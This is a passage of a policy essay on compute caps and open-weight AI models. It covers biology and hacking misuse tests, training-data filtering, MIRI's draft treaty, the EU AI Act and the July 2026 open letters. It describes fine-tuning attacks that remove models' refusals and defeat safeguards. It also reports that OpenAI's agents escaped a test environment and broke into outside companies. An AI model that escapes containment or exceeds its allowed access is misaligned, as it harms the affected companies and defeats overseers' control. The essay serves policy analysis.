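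Tests of open models offer some support for this worry, but the evidence is much less direct than for hacking. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on questions about planning, practical laboratory knowledge and errors in experiments. After fine-tuning, the model did better than human experts on one set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on that task.

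They compared these results with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1.

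Open models have become much more capable since then. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached the High level. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. Some open models have probably now reached the level at which OpenAI started taking special precautions.

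GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct.

None of this shows how much a model would help a novice who also has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds, but they can't safely run the equivalent experiment with a dangerous virus. A regulator would therefore have to decide about biology on weaker evidence than about hacking, and with more at stake.

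### Testing the worst case before release

Developers usually test the model they are about to release, with its safeguards in place. OpenAI instead tried to find out how dangerous others could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best training methods to play the role of an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a large budget, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

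For biology, they removed the model's refusals, taught it to use web searches better and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory procedures to which o3 had added deliberate errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of the model solved a task without hints.

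OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company considered whether an attacker could train the model to reach the High level in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. An internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after such training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

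This is probably the best available way to judge a release, but it has gaps. The researchers used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They were also limited to the methods of 2025. Someone who downloads gpt-oss can apply any method invented later, and the compute to do so will get cheaper. A regulator could require a safety margin to account for this, though nobody knows how wide it should be.

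Worst-case testing also doesn't make a model safer. If a model trained at the cap fails the test, the developer has to keep it closed or find a way to remove the dangerous ability before release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The most promising way to do that is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter worked in two stages:

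1. A program searched every document for terms that often appear in texts on dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of them to need further checks.
2. A small language model read the rest and rejected those that appeared to be about the dangerous topics rather than ordinary biology.

The filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, but showed no loss of other abilities.

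The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

That is impressive by the standards of the field, but fine-tuning 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost around $20 at the speed and price in DeepSeek's report. An attacker with millions of dollars could go much further, although collecting far more than 300 million tokens of relevant text might be harder than paying for the chips. The models were also small, each trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the lowest proposed cap. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

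The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried.

OpenAI's experience suggests that partly filtering training data achieves little. It roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's training data and found that the model was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

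### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. For the public release, it removed security-related material from the later part of pre-training and from reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on flaws that had recently become known in widely used software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on and three attempts per task.

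The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unfiltered version and 33.3 per cent for K3. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This reduction will make little difference to an attacker who can try many targets.

Good programmers can learn to find security flaws because they understand how programs work, and the same seems to be true of models. Removing this ability entirely might also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers. Dangerous biology is probably easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, since few customers need it.

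Moonshot AI says that it aimed to avoid extending the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's measurements, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, was already better, scoring 85.7 per cent. This principle is sensible for one company, but it allows an open developer to follow the closed ones to any level of danger three months later.

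Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI safety research company, have worked on modular training, which aims to confine a chosen kind of knowledge to a separate part of the model so that the developer can remove that part before release. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei called the research promising but gave no results. Modular training would have to pass the same tests as filtering. Attackers might teach the removed knowledge back to the model or supply it in documents, and knowledge of hacking might not separate cleanly from knowledge of programming.

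Modular training could also affect competition. A developer that uses filtering has to repeat some or all of the training to produce both a full and a safe version. If it used a removable module instead, it could sell the full model under supervision and release the model without the module, all from a single training run. Most businesses would probably find the released version just as good, but security companies would not, so incumbents would keep the security market.

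### The case that open models help defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the vulnerabilities were about 40 years old. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu argues such tools should be available to small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, rather than to a few companies with access to closed models. Moonshot likewise mentions teams that maintain old programs that rarely get a security review. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit from GLM-5.3.

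But defenders can get much of this benefit without an open release. In a collaboration with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. According to Anthropic, Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

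Defenders benefit from getting access to a model before everyone else. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. Zhipu partly followed this reasoning when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first. But two weeks is a short time for the maintainers of hundreds of projects to check and fix the flaws the model finds.

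A drawback of selective access is that the model's owner decides who counts as a defender, and will probably think of large firms before a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. The Firefox test adds to this concern, because each repair that well-connected defenders publish can show attackers where to look in versions that other people still run. Open models at least let those people search for flaws themselves.

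Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but AISI, which sells no models, also concludes that release creates a lasting risk of misuse. The argument that open models help defenders is considerably stronger for hacking than for biology, because finding a weakness in the human body does not allow anyone to repair it.

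### Counting only the added risk

Another reply is that a regulator should compare a release with what attackers can already use. If five similar models are available for download, a sixth adds little danger, and banning it would mostly deprive honest users. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss reflects this view. Wallace and colleagues considered the added risk more important than in earlier releases because a developer can do little after publishing weights.

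Wallace and colleagues also give the main objection to judging a release only by the risk it adds, which is that a long series of slightly better models can reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. If each model scores two points more than the previous one, twelve releases add 24 points, but a regulator who looks only at the added risk would approve all twelve. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

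The result also depends on which models the regulator uses for comparison. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, assuming that attackers could trick a closed model into helping them or split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. That assumption makes an open release look less harmful. If closed developers improve their safeguards, attackers will get less help from closed models, and an equally capable open model will add more risk. Incumbents would therefore strengthen the case against releasing rival models by making their own safer.

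A cap would slow this process but not stop it, since training methods would keep improving. Once one model near the cap was open, releasing others like it would add little risk, which would be an argument for releasing them too. The first release near the cap is therefore the most important decision, and a regulator can't correct it later.

### If a model is safe enough to exist, why not release it?

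Supporters of open weights can ask why only the developer should be allowed to have a model that is below the limit. The law bans models that are too dangerous to build, so the government has apparently decided that society can live with the models it allows.

Whether a capping regime has reason to restrict open release depends on what makes the model safe. Some models couldn't do serious harm even if a skilled attacker removed their safeguards and trained them further, so releasing their weights changes little. Others are acceptable only because their developer screens requests, watches for misuse and can switch the service off. Releasing the weights removes those controls, so a government can consistently allow such a model to exist and forbid its release.

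This answer is convincing only if supervision works. It failed in the Firefox test, where no hosting company noticed the researchers. A government that allows a closed model because it is supervised should therefore test the supervision as well as the model. Otherwise it would give up the benefits of open release for very little safety.

Whether a capping regime should restrict open release depends largely on the level of the cap. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the exploit tasks, and a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow much larger models. Many of the models just below such a cap would need supervision, and a rule that automatically allowed their release would be reckless.

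The case for restricting release is much weaker at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, at least at first. DeepSeek V3 used more than three times that much compute, and Kimi K2.5 almost six times. With current methods, a model trained at the cap would probably be less capable than open models that millions of people have already downloaded, so a ban on releasing it would mainly protect incumbents.

This would change as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match K2.5 about 19 months after K2.5's release, and later models trained with the same compute would surpass it. A cap low enough to make open release safe today would therefore have to fall over time, or the government would have to start testing models before release.

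### A lower limit for open models

One compromise is to set a second, lower limit for release. A developer could train models up to the cap but publish the weights only of those trained with, say, at most a tenth of that compute. This would leave room for outsiders to do some further training and keep the most capable models under supervision.

It would also give incumbents the kind of protection that the open-weight remedy is supposed to prevent. Open models could make up for the tenfold difference in compute only through better methods, as would also be true under a halt that leaves existing models in use. That would take about two years if methods improved threefold each year, and closed developers would be improving their own methods in the meantime.

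A limit based on tests of dangerous abilities would harm competition less. A model could be excellent at writing, translation or customer service and still pass, particularly if its developer had filtered out dangerous biology. Programming would be difficult because it is among the most valuable uses of AI, but the same skills are useful for hacking. The regulator would have to run tests like OpenAI's on each candidate model and leave a margin for improvements that people might make later.

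Delaying open release could help computer security, because a few months with a closed model would let defenders repair many flaws before attackers get the same abilities. Under a cap, a model released six months late would also stay competitive for longer than it would in today's market. Delay would help much less in biology, where defences could take years to develop. It would make sense to judge the two risks separately and allow a delayed release when hacking is the only concern.

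If a government keeps a model closed because its safety depends on supervision, the government also has to protect the weights from theft. A thief can remove the safeguards and run the model in private just as easily as someone who downloads it lawfully. Good security is expensive, so the companies that already lead would find a security requirement easiest to meet.

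## MIRI's draft treaty and the models already released

The most detailed proposal for a compute cap is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to make it safe. Dozens of existing models, including several that anyone can download, were trained with more compute than the cap allows. People could keep using those models, so the best open-weight models would predate the cap and outperform most models a newcomer could legally train.

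The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

### The limits

The draft sets three limits on training compute. The last two columns of the table apply them to a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek V3, at the training speed and chip price in DeepSeek's report.

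| Training compute | Rule above this level | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run | 45 billion | $16,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 450 billion | $160,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 4.5 trillion | $1.6 million |

Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. The 10²³ limit therefore applies to everyone who wants to improve an old model, whether they own it or downloaded it.

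A fourth limit would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴, if they used 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed.

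### Why the cap is below existing models

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models well above the cap.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the MIRI Technical Governance Team calls its own cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence, since nobody knows how much compute that would take. The team would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, when it may be too late. The team did not think the best models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted new models to stay below them as a precaution.

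The cap is also low to account for improvements in training methods before the agreement begins. The team imagined that it would begin in one to two years. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025. A newcomer could therefore train a model about as good as R1 or gpt-oss, but not one much better, because the agreement also restricts research into better training methods.

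Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open models of 2026 are much more capable than R1, so they are now the relevant comparison. The later an agreement took effect, the further newcomers under it would start behind the models already released.

### What people could do with old open models

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have public weights. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using these open-weight models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

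The lower limit leaves a good deal of room for small ones. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, the calculation is:

10²² ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 billion tokens

That is about ten times as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A company could teach the model its own records or a new language without asking for permission.

It could also remove the model's safeguards. The longest fine-tuning attack in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning this model on that many tokens would use less than a hundredth of the unmonitored allowance. The draft therefore does little to stop people with modest means from misusing open weights. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and removing R1's refusals doesn't bring anyone closer to building that.

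The upper limit matters more for reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's estimates, the training that turned DeepSeek V3 into the updated R1 of May 2025 took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times what the draft allows for post-training. A developer could not legally repeat that training in one run on another old base model, but could fine-tune the model on R1's answers, which takes far less compute, if the rules on training methods allowed it.

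Preventing large modifications may be harder than Scher and colleagues suggest. The draft limits each training run but has no rule for adding up successive runs. Ten teams could fine-tune the same open model in turn, each using just under 10²² FLOP and starting from the weights the previous team published. Together they would use almost 10²³ FLOP without any approval. Aguirre's accounting rules would close this gap. Someone with 16 H100s could also break the law and finish a large modification in 73 days, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of that size.

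Memory would be a more practical obstacle for many users. Standard fine-tuning of all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek V3 needs about 10.7 terabytes of memory, or about 134 H100s. This work would have to happen in a monitored site even if the run needed no approval, unless the user trained only a small set of added weights. Just running Kimi K3 requires three servers with eight H100s each, which the draft lists as an example of a cluster that requires monitoring. Slower machines with plenty of memory, such as the two Apple desktops that can hold Muse Spark Open, could stay under the limit.

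Companies could keep their chips and use them remotely, but the rules would be easier on large operators. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are once inspectors had equipped them, while owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into shared facilities. The council could also limit chip production to replacements and modest growth, and the draft restricts research into more efficient chips. Both measures would help preserve the incumbents' hardware lead and would slow the fall in the cost of running a large open model.

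### Who would be left with what

| | Who may use it | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Old open-weight model | Anyone with suitable chips | Anyone, up to 10²³ FLOP per run |
| Old closed model | Its owner and the owner's customers | Its owner, up to 10²³ FLOP per run |
| New model | Its developer, and others if the developer shares it | Initial training up to 10²⁴ FLOP, then the same limit on post-training |

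In all three cases, runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. The draft does not require owners of old closed models to share them. Even governments that join would get access only with the owner's permission.

Under the draft treaty, a newcomer would usually do better to adapt an older open model than to train its own. Earlier releases would be very valuable because they would be the only models above the cap that a newcomer could own and alter. But the newcomer would still compete with the owners of better closed models. Because the draft restricts research as well as compute, its effect would be closer to a freeze than to an ordinary cap.

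Extra inference compute might make up some of the difference by letting a weaker model reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports that models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300, about a fourteenth as many. Extra reasoning stopped helping after a certain point, and the models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

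The larger models' advantage depended on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120B with its smaller sibling, gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained with a ninth of the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. So a newcomer restricted to 10²⁴ FLOP could probably compete on routine work if it used more compute per task, but would struggle with the hardest and most valuable jobs.

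Under the draft, the best chance to help newcomers would come before the agreement took effect. A government worried about entrenchment could persuade or pay a leading developer to publish a strong model before then, and everyone could keep it afterward. But the same government might prefer that no such model be published, for the safety reasons that lead people to propose caps.

### Approval by two governments

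Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance, hand over the training code and give the technical body supervised access to all the data. Inspectors from the United States and China at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes.

The compute involved is small by current standards. A French startup planning a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would spend about $80,000 on chips and need the consent of two foreign governments. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to study safer data took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP each, so those runs would have needed approval too. However, the technical body could exempt safety evaluations and other work it considered safe.

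The draft sets no deadline for a decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal. A state could complain to the Executive Council, but the council's initial members are the same two governments, the United States and China, and most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The two governments would have some reason to treat each other's companies fairly, because each could retaliate, but other countries would have no comparable leverage.

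*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more favorable to newcomers on this point. It let an international agency decide whether a developer could go ahead. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could proceed, although the agency could extend the period. A council of 15 states, ten of them elected, would have overseen the agency. The agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the later draft, the technical body passes such information to the United States and China so that they can check compliance themselves.

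Scher and colleagues defend the change by arguing that neither power is likely to trust an agency's findings without checking them, and that a small council can react quickly. These are good reasons to give both governments a role in inspections, but weaker reasons to let either one block a modest training run in a third country.

### Sharing research and publishing new models

Article VIII restricts research that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train it. It also covers distributed training methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored sites. Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning they monitor it, or banned. Nobody could publish, teach or fund banned research.

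This would affect open developers in particular. If officials classed an advance like DeepSeek's method for training R1 as banned research, publishing it would be illegal, but so would developing it.

The draft is less clear about methods that incumbents discovered earlier and kept secret. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the list to allow methods that existed before the agreement, but the draft does not specify how much detail the list must contain or whether outsiders may read it. A public list with full descriptions would considerably reduce the incumbents' advantage. If the list gave only names, incumbents could keep using methods that newcomers could not look up and perhaps could not lawfully rediscover.

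The draft neither forbids nor requires publishing the weights of a new model trained within the limits, and it doesn't explicitly give the technical body the power to decide. The most relevant passage is in an appendix's list of preparatory steps, which suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

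In practice, inspectors might prevent open releases. A government that can refuse a training run for any reason can also require a promise to keep the weights private before approving it. The two governments might do this for safety, or because an open release would compete with their own companies.

A clause allowing publication by default would remove much of this uncertainty. The technical body could already demand and test a copy of the finished model, so it would be well placed to object to a dangerous release. It would usually have little reason to object to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, since stronger models would already be on thousands of private machines. An exception might be a model trained specifically for biology.

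### Release under other caps

Miotti sets his cap at the same level but does not exempt older models, so everyone with a copy of R1 or Llama 3.1 405B would have to delete it. Governments would have to find copies on private computers, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible. If law-abiding companies deleted their copies and others did not, the ban would mostly hurt the people it was meant to protect.

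Miotti's second threshold, at 10²¹ FLOP, may be a greater obstacle to open release. Anyone who develops or uses a model between the two thresholds would have to show that they have suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A model with only one billion parameters passes 10²¹ FLOP after training on about 170 billion tokens, far less text than developers now commonly use. The rule would probably cover most small Qwen models and everyone who uses them. Depending on how governments wrote the details, a hobbyist might need an audit to run a model on a laptop. The treaty does not mention open weights, but a strict security requirement would be hard to reconcile with publishing them.

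Aguirre's proposal in *Keep the Future Human* would leave much more room for open-weight models. He favours hard limits on computation because governments can control it far more easily than the capabilities of complex software, but he sets those limits high. Training DeepSeek V3 used about a three-hundredth of his 10²⁷ FLOP cap, so outsiders could legally train it much further. He would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the full speed of about 100,000 H100s. No ordinary user of an open model would come near that limit, but a leading developer might. It is the only one of these limits that would restrict an incumbent's use of its chips without also burdening smaller companies.

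Of the three proposals, Aguirre's would therefore restrict open developers the least, but it would also permit the most dangerous models.

### MIRI's answer on concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the agreement. It would gather AI chips in fewer places and let officials watch training runs and track researchers who had worked on restricted topics. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

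Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to develop institutions that could prevent this.

This argument is strong if superintelligence is realistic in the near future, because the market power of a company that owns an old chatbot is trivial compared with control over a superintelligence. The draft's harm to competition matters much more to people who doubt that superintelligence is close. The reply is about control over a future system, and it does not address the companies whose existing models would stay ahead of anything a competitor could lawfully train.

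Other countries would also find it hard to change or leave the arrangement once they had joined. They could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council could ignore their recommendations and adopt its own amendments without their consent. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable all its larger chip clusters.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders could require progress on the problem of concentrated power, among other conditions, before lifting it, but they propose no measures to reduce the incumbents' advantage in the meantime.

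## Rules that bind only the most capable models

MIRI's draft would restrict anyone who trains a model of moderate size, even if they are far behind the leaders. Governments have mostly chosen narrower rules that impose duties only on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute or capability. None of these rules is a cap, but a capping regime would need similar thresholds and would have to specify how they apply to released weights. A rule that burdens only the leaders should help everyone behind them, including open developers, at least while they stay behind.

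### Europe's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires every developer of such a model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts open models from this requirement.

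To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences with restrictions based on the number of users. Llama 3.1's licence, with its threshold of 700 million monthly users, would not qualify. Kimi K3's probably wouldn't either, because it requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement. The Apache licence that Meta chose for Muse Glimmer should qualify.

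The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model does so if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

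Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

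Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the threshold. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass it after about 16 trillion training tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

That is hardly more text than Meta used for Llama, so K3 is probably above the threshold. DeepSeek V3 used a third of the threshold compute, and Kimi K2.5 used a little over half. The presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not K2.5, although K2.5 scores 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Efficient open developers can stay below a compute threshold, and so outside the rules, for a long time unless the Commission designates their models individually.

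*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of rules based on pre-training scale, since developers increasingly improve their models through reasoning at the time of use. The Act partly accounts for the problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but it doesn't count inference compute after release.

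Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $20 million in chip time at the speed and price in DeepSeek's report on V3. The training that turned V3 into the updated R1 added only about a fifth of V3's original compute. A startup could therefore build on an open systemic-risk model such as Llama 3.1 405B without being regulated like Meta, whereas under Aguirre's accounting rules all the compute Meta used would count toward the startup's model.

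The duties fit open models less well after release, because the developer can no longer correct other people's copies and securing the weights against theft becomes pointless. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, accounts for this by waiving the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### The Diffusion Rule and its moving line

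The United States had adopted a similar idea six months before the code. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited exports of AI chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. An exporter could work out whether the control applied in four steps:

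1. Count the operations used to train the model. If there were 10²⁶ or fewer, the control did not apply.
2. Check whether the developer had published the weights. Published weights were exempt, whatever their training compute.
3. Compare an unpublished model with the most powerful open-weight model. If the unpublished model was less powerful, it was exempt too.
4. For any remaining model, get a licence before sending the weights abroad. Companies based in the United States or certain allied countries had an exception for most destinations, while many other applicants could expect a refusal.

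The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ FLOP or the level of the best open model, whichever was higher. This makes sense for an export control, because stopping a foreign buyer from getting a closed model achieves little if the buyer can download a better one.

The Commerce Department exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and judged that, for now, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Training Llama 3.1 405B had used 38 per cent of that amount of compute.

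The third step would have been hard to apply to later models, because the most capable open model was not the one with the most training compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, K2.5 used about a ninetieth of the training compute of Grok 4, a closed model above the line, yet it scored slightly higher. If officials compared capabilities, K2.5's release would have freed Grok 4's weights for export, but if they compared training compute, those weights would have stayed under export controls even though anyone could download a model about as good.

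Either way, the rule's weakness was that it could not restrict open developers. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them worldwide without one. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

A compute cap could also be tied to the best open model. The law might, for example, forbid training with more than three times the compute used for that model. Incumbents that wanted to go further would have to wait for a stronger open model or release one themselves, so even companies that make their money by selling access would have a reason to open their models. But a single careless release would raise the limit for everybody, and nobody could lower it again by withdrawing the model. That probably rules out this design for a cap meant to prevent dangerous models,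 unless an open model has to pass safety tests before it can raise the limit.

### The letters of July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to matching the leading closed models, which made how to treat open weights an urgent political question. The Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models, including sanctions on developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

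On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined that weekend. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 corporate signatories by early August. The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted safeguards aimed at demonstrated harms and did not propose a capability level at which different rules should begin.

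Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. In its reply of 27 July, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would achieve little. Terrorists and criminals would ignore the ban, and American AI companies would gain protection from competition. The ban also would not stop an authoritarian government from secretly training a powerful model for its army, which is the danger that worries him most.

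Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and action against large-scale distillation. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests. Testing would determine case by case whether open release makes a model more dangerous.

The next day, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but they do not call for a slowdown yet.

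The statement had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August. About half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. One count on 28 July found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, equal to 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of their respective employees on LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories.

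A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

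OpenAI thus supported both documents within a few days. The two positions can be consistent, since a company can want current open models to circulate freely and still want a common limit on the most capable future models. In an essay for the news site Truthout, Scott sees the combination as a plan for two tiers, in which ordinary AI spreads everywhere while a few companies keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them.

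### Would slowing the leaders help their challengers?

Amodei thinks it would. In a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker, he says that Anthropic designs its policy proposals to slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He cites SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic supported, which he says completely exempts companies below a revenue threshold of $500 million. That slightly overstates the exemption, because a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still has some reporting duties. But Moonshot, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, would have been exempt from the heavier duties.

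He applies the same reasoning to *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's preferred version would limit the pace of the best models but not of those catching up. He says this would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers.

A simple calculation shows how much it might help. Suppose the best closed model is six months ahead of the best open one, roughly the gap that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* assumes. The leaders agree to progress at half their former speed, and the open developers carry on as before. Measured in months of normal progress, the leaders are at 6 + 0.5t after t months and the followers are at t:

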